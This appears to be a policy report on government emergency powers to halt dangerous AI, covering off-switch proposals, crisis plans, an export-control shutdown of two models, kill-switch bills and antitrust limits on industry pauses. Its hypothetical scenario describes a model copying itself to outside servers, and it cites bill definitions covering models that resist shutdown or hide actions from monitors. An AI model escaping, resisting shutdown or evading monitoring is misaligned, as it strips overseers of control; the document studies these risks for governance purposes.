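The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think advanced AI will probably cause human extinction on the current path. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere, perhaps for decades. Governments would need to know where the large stocks of AI chips are and what they are running. The switch could have levels, from a short halt on some activities to a long moratorium, and a first version might cover only the United States. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that a halt is needed should want the option. But the paper is a research agenda with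 about 400 questions, including who should command the switch and how to balance false alarms against missed emergencies.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis, so governments should prepare their response beforehand. They propose giving AI security institutes formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. Contingency powers, triggered by conditions fixed in advance, would let officials demand data from companies quickly, impose temporary restrictions on operations and open international channels. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and allied institutes would form joint teams of technical experts to diagnose a problem and help contain it.

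They also recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties. States would agree in advance on a draft that covers the scope, main obligations and means of implementation, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis. Their example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which had a US-led draft ready years before countries reached agreement. This is good evidence that a ready draft can shorten the last stage of a negotiation, but weaker evidence for an emergency that lasts days, because political support for the draft still took years to build.

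| Plan | In charge | Trigger | Information needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A new preparedness office, which alerts the president | Red lines set in advance | Staff interviews, hotline reports, auditors' findings | Halt development, secure the weights, convene experts |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, AI security institutes and government departments together | Shared criteria, still to be agreed | Test results, incident reports, tracking of computing power | Rapid containment, mainly by developers |
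| Stix and colleagues | Not specified | None, though a national-event threshold marks serious cases | Threat models, tests and monitoring | Limits on deployment and permissions |
| CNAS | CAISI, with a White House working group | Left to contingency plans | Voluntary company reports, mandatory if these fall short | Faster policy changes and a joint response by agencies |
| Mengesha | An unspecified public authority | Thresholds that each participant declares | If-then plans filed in advance | Each participant does what it promised |
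| Barnett and Scher | Undecided: perhaps the US, the UN Security Council or a coalition | Undecided, and different for each level | Location and use of AI chips, model capabilities | A halt, up to worldwide and for decades |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | AI security institutes with crisis mandates, under national governments | Conditions fixed in advance | Company data on request, outside monitoring | Temporary restrictions, international channels, ready-made agreements |

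### A model copies itself to outside servers

To see the gaps more easily, suppose that staff at an American developer discover at two in the morning that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers at two cloud companies, one in the United States and one abroad. The copies have not harmed anyone so far, and nobody knows whether there are more.

In the first hour, the staff have to decide whether this is an emergency. If the developer has followed the advice of Somani and colleagues, they have a protocol for whom to alert. Stix and colleagues, however, would still class the event as a deviation, because the damage is far below the scale of a national event. They recognize this difficulty and describe a "suspended" loss of control, in which a system may be gathering resources but has not yet caused harm, but they leave open which deviations should count as warnings. Mengesha notes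 that companies' safety policies have no explicit trigger or protocol for almost exactly this case, a model that escapes but fails to improve itself.

By three o'clock, the company is ready to call the government. Under the plan by Wasil and colleagues, it would call a hotline or the preparedness office, while CNAS's proposal would make CAISI the natural contact. Either could work if everyone had agreed on it beforehand. If the executives want to wait until they know more, an auditor inside the company or a worried employee could call instead.

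Between four and eight, the official on duty must tell senior officials what the company has confirmed, what it only suspects and what decision it needs. Meanwhile, somebody has to ask the American cloud company to freeze the account and preserve the evidence. A good response guide would contain the right phone number, and Mengesha's registry would show what the cloud company had promised to do. It is less clear whether the cloud company should act on the developer's word alone or wait for an official order. Waiting could give the model time to move again, but a company that acts on any urgent phone call is vulnerable to hoaxes.

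Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government stop the dangerous system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours of the warning signs. This plan suits a model that is still under its developer's control, but they acknowledge that the government has few options once the weights have got out. They also don't specify which official would sign the order to stop development. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing temporary restrictions for such an emergency, but leave each government to decide who imposes them.

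The foreign server is harder to contain. Gruetzemacher points out that containing a system spread across borders will require either cooperation or violating another country's sovereignty. If the server is in an allied country, a joint team of AI security institutes could handle much of the work. If it is in a rival's territory, Wilkinson and colleagues would want a diplomatic back-channel already in place. Someone still has to decide who contacts the other government and how much to reveal about the model.

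In the afternoon, other developers with similar models start to hear rumours. A coordinated pause might begin at this point. Wilkinson and colleagues want existing industry bodies to have emergency channels, through which these developers would get the news. It remains unclear who would tell them to stop, on what evidence, and whether they would have to obey.

Journalists are likely to start asking questions on the first day of an AI emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare their explanations in advance and investigate jointly with allies, because disputes over the cause can wreck a common response. They propose that institutes, intelligence agencies, independent bodies and the news media help form an early account of events. They do not choose a spokesperson, and these bodies could easily give different accounts even if all are well informed.

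On the second day, officials must decide how far to escalate. Gruetzemacher's ladder of responses to a hostile system runs from closer monitoring to cutting off power, and at the top, governments would accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He says such steps need authorisation at the level of national security, but he doesn't name who would decide when to escalate or de-escalate. Barnett and Scher list shutting down a highly capable model that has escaped as a question for further research, so an off switch that stopped every new training run might still leave this model running.

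### What governments have built

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes some standard measures for incident response. It calls for updating the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's incident response playbooks and creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Four months later, CNAS called the plan an ambitious foundation but also a "high-level blueprint", with open questions about implementation and legal authority. Many of its initiatives still needed detailed rules and dedicated resources. CNAS wanted AI companies to help revise the playbooks and to have representatives in the new centre, which seems sensible because a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise.

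Both measures should help in the early hours of the hypothetical case, when officials need a procedure and a way to warn others. They would be less useful later that morning, when somebody has to order a halt. A cybersecurity playbook also suits a stolen or escaped model better than an alarming test result, which involves no intrusion.

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a more senior body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super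 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, which would be valuable in an emergency because a warning that reached Clayton would pass through few layers before reaching the president. But Fortune mentions no response plan and no power to stop a model, and none of the members whom Fortune and Carter name comes from CAISI or an emergency agency. The leadership is also slightly unclear. Fortune reports that Clayton is in charge and Ferguson is a member, whereas *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the two men lead it together. Who is in charge hardly matters for consultations but would matter a good deal in an emergency.

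China's TC260 standards committee added preventing loss of control as a principle in the 2025 update to its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The update also calls for more consensus on dealing with the risk collaboratively. This may make it easier to start talks between China and other governments, but they would still need to agree on a procedure.

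### Existing agencies or a new one

CNAS and Wilkinson et al. propose building on AI security institutes, which already have technical staff and working relationships with developers. This is quicker than creating an agency. Wasil et al. prefer a dedicated office because an AI emergency could involve several departments, and because forecasting threats and planning for them take different skills from machine learning research.

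Both arguments are reasonable, but giving an institute the whole job has a drawback. Much of what an institute knows depends on companies letting it see their models, and they may become less open if the people who test a model can also shut it down. It would probably be better for the institute to establish the facts and for another official to decide on a halt. The Super Intelligence Force could supply that official if the president gave it the task and the staff to do it. Without this division of labour, a new body would only be another office for the developer to contact.

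### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Wilkinson and colleagues want contingency powers to take effect automatically, so that officials don't spend the first day arguing about whether there is a crisis. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* similarly argues that escalation must come early enough for countries to contain the problem together. Gruetzemacher would reserve automatic measures for accidents and have people with the authority to decide choose how to respond to a hostile system.

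False alarms are the main difficulty with automatic triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 serious alerts is a real emergency, and that a trigger catches 90% of the real ones but also goes off for 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 alerts, it would catch 4.5 of the five real emergencies on average and go off for about 20 of the other 995, so fewer than one activation in five would be genuine. The same problem arises whenever real emergencies are rare compared with alerts. Mengesha notes that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

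This suggests automating the steps that do little harm if they prove unnecessary and leaving the more disruptive ones to judgement. Twenty needless phone calls or requests for data would be a nuisance, but that many national halts would be a disaster and would probably lead the government to abandon the trigger. An alert could automatically bring officials together and oblige the company to preserve evidence, while a named person decided whether to stop anything. Freezing a single suspicious account falls in between, and might be worth automating if the owner could regain access quickly.

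### Speed and accountability

Emergency powers that take effect within hours leave parliaments and courts little time to review them. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments act fast but require scrutiny, judicial limits and transparency, so that governments cannot use these powers to bypass democratic control. Mengesha's registry raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. The scenarios could be public while the responses stay restricted to the authority and the parties concerned, which would protect sensitive plans but leave outsiders unable to judge them.

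An off switch would concentrate far more power. Barnett and Scher accept that someone might use it illegitimately, and that a hostile AI might try to turn off its competitors. But they think it carries relatively little risk of authoritarian control, because many countries would build it together and could accept the same obligations. They compare it with a future in which one country wins the race and imposes a halt on everyone else. The comparison is persuasive to anyone who agrees with them that superintelligence will require coordinated control in any case, but someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has a good reason not to build the switch.

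A time limit would reduce the problem for smaller measures. An order might lapse after three days, for example, unless a court or legislature extended it. But a time limit would work poorly for an escaped model, because the danger may outlast the order. To extend it, the government would have to show the court why the danger remained, using evidence it might be reluctant to share.

### Whether planning makes a premature halt more likely

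A government with an off switch may be too quick to use it. Gruetzemacher's argument for making society more resilient gives some support to this worry. He expects leaders to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. He sees this as a benefit because hesitation could be fatal, but the same confidence would also make an unnecessary shutdown easier to order. Critics may also distrust an off switch whose designers want the world to use it eventually, as Barnett and Scher openly do.

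CNAS expects that if officials have practised their response, a single accident is less likely to cause a panic that could set American AI back by years. It compares this risk with what happened to nuclear power, whose development stalled for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. An official without a plan may also have only two choices, to do nothing or to stop everything, and stopping everything can look safer after a frightening accident.

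Neither side has direct evidence from AI. The design of the plan probably matters more than whether one exists. A plan that contains only a general halt could well lead to a premature one, because officials under pressure will use the measures they have. If they can freeze an account, restrict one model or stop one company's training run, they have less need for a general halt and more time to find out whether the danger justifies it.

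## Legal powers to stop an AI system

Officials can freeze an account or stop one company's training run only if a law lets them order it. In an emergency, it matters who may give the order and on what finding, how quickly it takes effect, whether it covers training or only release, how the company can appeal, and when the order expires. The United States and the United Kingdom would have to rely mostly on laws written for other purposes. The European Union has a power written for AI models, but it works slowly. China can suspend AI services offered to the public, though it is less clear how its regulators would stop a training run.

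### An export letter that worked as a recall

The closest American example of an emergency halt came from export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

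The order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can write privately to one company and require a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and withdrew both models within hours.

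Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

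Export control is also an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. It doesn't prevent a company from training the model or serving it to Americans. The June order became a global halt only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer with better records could have kept serving the models to Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, though Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

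### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Commerce can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer, so the order's legality depends largely on whether letting someone prompt a model and get a reply counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. The rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the user of a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control and were still on the department's website.

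Commerce could reply that access to a model eventually gives the technology away. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled software. An engineer can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from compiled software, but the rules don't count giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, although it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

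Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are exports. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. The argument is stronger for blocking those answers than for blocking a model that mostly answers harmless questions. To defend the whole ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate harmful answers from harmless ones, which the company and the government disagreed about.

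In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Commerce Department does not yet have this authority. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

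Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its main argument is that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

The complaint also relied on an exception in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. The exception protects "informational materials", such as books and films, so that sanctions do not block the exchange of ideas. If a model and its answers count as such materials, a president could not use the sanctions law to cut off foreign users. This argument would have been difficult to win against the June letter, because Commerce relied on export law, where the related exception covers only software that is already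 widely available. The sanctions exception also covers only material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request.

A more general objection is based on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of great economic and political significance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the sanctions law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, although a majority did not join that part of the opinion. It would be at least as surprising to find a power to switch off any American model in a law that does not mention hosted AI. The government would answer that Congress wrote export law broadly because nobody can predict which technologies will become dangerous, and that courts usually defer to the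 executive on national security. An order against one model with a known fault would probably survive this objection more easily than a permanent licensing system for the whole industry.

Judges would have limited room to examine the evidence because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would be harder to argue that Commerce merely misjudged the danger.

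No court decided any of these questions. Commerce lifted the controls after about three weeks, and Legion dropped its suit once foreign users had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Legion's lawyer said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning or process. Officials can therefore use the same kind of letter in the next emergency, but they will face the same legal doubts. Short orders are particularly hard to test in court, because they can end before a judge rules.

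### Other federal powers

Remote access is less of an obstacle under the sanctions law than under export law, because the Treasury has already used the sanctions law to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But the president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. That requirement would fit a foreign government's use of an American model better than an American model that escaped by itself. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

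The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence contracts first. It is meant to secure production rather than stop it, though a president might try to use it to take computing power away from a dangerous training run. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an emergency plan should not rely on them.

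The Communications Act of 1934 contains a much blunter power, which lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. If the courts accepted that these facilities include a data centre's network connections, an order could isolate a model from the outside world. The order would also cut off the data centre's other customers, and training inside the building could continue.

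Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, creates no power to stop a model. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies are to design a voluntary framework for the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

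That disclaimer applies only to the section on the framework, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Commerce therefore did not contradict the text of the order when it imposed a licence on Anthropic ten days later under a different law, though developers could understandably feel misled. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the framework is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, raises the concern that major developers may decline to take part or that the review may be too short to find the risks. Both concerns can be right, since a company may cooperate because it fears an export letter while the government still has no ordinary procedure for acting on what the review finds.

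### Bills in Congress

Two bipartisan House bills from July 2026 would give the government an explicit power to stop a model. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, and Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the *FRONTIER Act*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
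| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the order can stop | Operation of a model and access to it | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Speed | The company complies as soon as practicable | The order takes effect on delivery and sets a timeline |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order; appeals court within 60 days | The bill allows for orders to be set aside, limited or suspended |
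| Duration | No expiry date | The order can lapse, and the Secretary can renew or rescind it |

The Kill Switch Act defines incidents more broadly than most existing laws do. It covers cases where a model causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also cases where a model interferes with an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitoring system, so officials would not have to wait for anyone to be hurt. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so an alarming test result could not trigger an order.

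This exclusion might have kept the bill from applying to the July breach by OpenAI's agents, the incident that made it topical. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The printed text dates from July 13, about a week before the disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

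The FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on a forecast. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those incidents include help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. The bill also covers training and internal use, which a law about products on the market would not cover. If a licensed outside verifier concludes that a model from one of the largest developers poses an imminent risk, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

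The order would have to state what it restricts, why, and what would lead the Secretary to lift it. A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis, while a final one needs a written finding with facts and reasons. This seems a sensible way to combine speed with accountability, because officials could act on incomplete evidence but could not keep the order in force on that evidence alone.

Neither bill deals well with a model that has copied itself to rented servers. A Kill Switch Act order goes to the company responsible for the model. A FRONTIER Act order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but a cloud company that has unwittingly rented servers to the model may be neither. The most urgent task, freezing those servers, could still depend on the cloud company's voluntary cooperation.

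The penalties also weigh less on larger companies. The Kill Switch Act sets a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The maximum fine would be about 15 times average daily revenue from the technology for a company at that threshold, but about 15% of it for a company earning $50 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay the fine for a week while it contested the order. A startup with a dangerous model and few customers would fall outside the bill.

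In September, senators were working on a narrower bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

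### Why a duty to report is not a power to stop

American states have moved faster than Congress, but on incident reporting rather than on powers to stop an AI system. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. A company that fails to report can face a penalty.

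Neither law lets the officials who receive a report order the company to stop training or withdraw a model. If a developer told California's emergency office that a model had escaped, the office could alert other agencies and ask the company to act, but it would then have to wait for the company or for a federal official with a suitable power. The report is still valuable because anyone with the power to order a halt must first learn of the incident.

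Congress might also replace these duties. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting, risk transparency and audits. An outline Trahan published in November would instead let states keep more protective laws, though the bill text had not appeared. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would be shorter than California's in most cases. Its limits on state law would matter more to a state that wanted to add its own power to halt a model.

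### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Outside the United States, the closest thing to a power to stop a model looks quite different in each place.

| | EU: AI Act, Article 93 | UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | China: interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The European Commission | The King in Council, or a senior minister if delay would be serious | The internet regulator and other authorities |
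| Required finding | The measure is necessary and appropriate | An emergency has happened or is about to, and the need is urgent | A serious breach of the rules, or a refusal to correct one |
| What it can stop | A general-purpose model's availability on the market | Almost any specified activity | A service offered to the public |
| Appeal | EU courts | Judicial review | Administrative review or a lawsuit |
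| Duration | No fixed limit | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | No fixed limit |

The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

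The main weakness of the Commission's procedure is its speed. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. It may also evaluate the model itself. This procedure suits a safety dispute that lasts several weeks, but Article 93 sets no timetable for a crisis that lasts a weekend. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could stop Europeans from using a model much more easily than it could stop a company from training one. It could not stop an American developer from training a model or serving customers outside Europe.

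The UK's Civil Contingencies Act does not mention AI, but emergency regulations made under it can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity or taking over property. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes energy supplies, communications and the supply of money, so an AI system that disrupted them would qualify. The emergency need only be about to occur, so ministers could in principle act on a forecast. They would have to show that the regulations were proportionate and that existing laws were not enough.

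Governments are cautious about using the Act because it is broad, and the UK government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister might hesitate to use them for the first time over a disputed test result. The narrower Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct certain organisations, including large data centres, to deal with threats to national security. It was designed for attacks on networks, but an instruction to a data centre could also help to isolate a misbehaving model running there.

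China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases, from prevention to reconstruction, for handling natural disasters, accidents, public health crises and threats to social order, whatever technology is involved. Officials organise the work under what they call "One Plan, Three Systems", which combines an emergency plan with supporting institutions, operating procedures and laws. Local governments and agencies already know this sequence, so they do not need a new one for AI. But the law does not specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop.

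The standards committee TC260 has tried to fill part of this gap with a response guide for generative AI services, which helps providers classify security incidents by severity and plan their response. The guide is practical guidance and has no legal force to compel a shutdown. Regulators have separate legal power to suspend a generative AI service for serious violations, and under the Cybersecurity Law the State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public order.

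China's 2023 measures on generative AI do not apply to research that a company has not offered to the public, so they have the same gap as the EU's rules. Chinese officials also have many informal ways to make a company stop. A foreign government would struggle to rely on these in a joint pause, since it could not read in advance what would trigger an order or what would end it.

### Abuse, error and silence

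A government that can stop any AI model within hours can also ruin the company that makes it. Anthropic had reason to worry about this before June, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance. A federal judge later described the Pentagon's measures as illegal, according to the title of WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That case involved different powers and doesn't prove that Commerce had political motives. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the June controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. In these circumstances, even a justified halt would look like a punishment to many people.

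Officials can also be mistaken. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* sides with Anthropic, arguing that all software has flaws that need fixing and that a flaw alone is not a national security crisis. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt cybersecurity defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. These critics make a good case that the halt did considerable harm. But the facts will often be just as disputed in a real emergency, so their arguments do not show that it was wrong to act before the facts were clear.

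Shutdown orders may harm preparedness most by discouraging companies from disclosing weaknesses. The June order followed a warning to the government from another company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If reporting a weakness can lead to a worldwide shutdown, partners may hesitate to report one, and a developer may avoid looking closely for weaknesses in its own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that the order had raised concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. Secrecy makes this worse because companies that cannot find out what triggered the order cannot judge whether their own reports would lead to another.

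Published criteria would help with all three problems. Just Security suggests that Commerce explain publicly what threat it is addressing, what a company must do about it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment. Mayer Brown proposes publishing a control that is based on technical features and applies to every developer. Some details would have to stay secret, since a precise description of a dangerous ability could help an attacker, but the government could publish the level of risk that justifies an order. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards and the process.

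An expiry date makes it harder for a mistaken or vindictive order to last. The British limit of 30 days is one model, and it helps that Parliament must also approve the regulations within seven. For a single AI company, 30 days without a review could still be too long, so a renewable order of a few days would be safer.

Review of a shutdown order has to be quick to be useful. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would then have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company received any decision, and longer before a court gave one. Judges with security clearance and access to technical advisers could shorten this, but they would have to be appointed and trained before the emergency.

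Protecting people who report problems is harder. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies' reports from freedom of information requests and treats voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason for a smaller fine. It cannot guarantee that an honest report will never lead to a shutdown, because some reports should. But the government can offer better treatment to a company that reports early, such as letting it fix the fault under supervision while officials restrict only the dangerous function. In June, according to DW, Commerce lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. If the department had published such terms beforehand, developers would have known what they could do to keep a model running or get it back.

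## Antitrust law and agreements to pause

Companies could agree among themselves to pause, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, and this might be faster than waiting for Congress to order a pause. In the United States, however, rivals who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and the risk is greatest for the kinds of pause that companies are most likely to keep to.

### Why a joint halt looks like a limit on output

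Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts read the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, and such cases can take years. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps because together they can make something that neither could make alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

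A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts do not ask whether the parties had a good reason for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can also prosecute the competitors as criminals.

A joint halt resembles an agreement to limit output because the developers promise one another to supply less than they otherwise would. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts "ordinarily" condemn such limits as illegal per se. The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, and applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed rules, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it hard to make the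 same argument, since each can sell its model without any agreement with the others.

Antitrust law can also apply to agreements to slow research. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled, so no court decided at trial whether the agreement was illegal. The case also differs from an AI pause because the carmakers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, while AI developers would be delaying something they considered dangerous.

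### The four versions of a pause

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as an obstacle to their coordinated pausing scheme but left the analysis to lawyers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies antitrust law to the scheme.

A company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk because a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. If OpenAI published an alarming test result and Anthropic independently decided to stop similar work, the two companies would not have made an agreement, even if each correctly guessed what the other would do.

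An agreement to pause carries the most antitrust risk because the companies would sign a contract to withhold products, and a court could find that contract illegal per se.

The mutual auditor is easier to defend because each developer contracts only with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's sales, and courts can infer an agreement among rivals from their separate dealings with the same third party. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same proposal to several film distributors, naming all of them as recipients. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, partly because each knew that the plan needed the others. Developers would join a mutual auditor knowing the same thing, so Alaga and Schuett were probably too optimistic in thinking that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust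 problem.

A legal requirement to pause would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors.

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry less antitrust risk than a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, none of which has to reduce what customers can buy. Legal uncertainty may still discourage such cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models they had already released. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

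### What makes a pause credible also proves an agreement

A plaintiff's hardest task in a Section 1 case is often proving that the companies agreed. A well-designed pause would make this easy, a problem Felstead calls the "real quagmire". The written commitment is the agreement, and the notices that trigger the pause show the companies acting on it together. Verification records show that they monitored one another, and penalties show that they meant the commitment to be binding.

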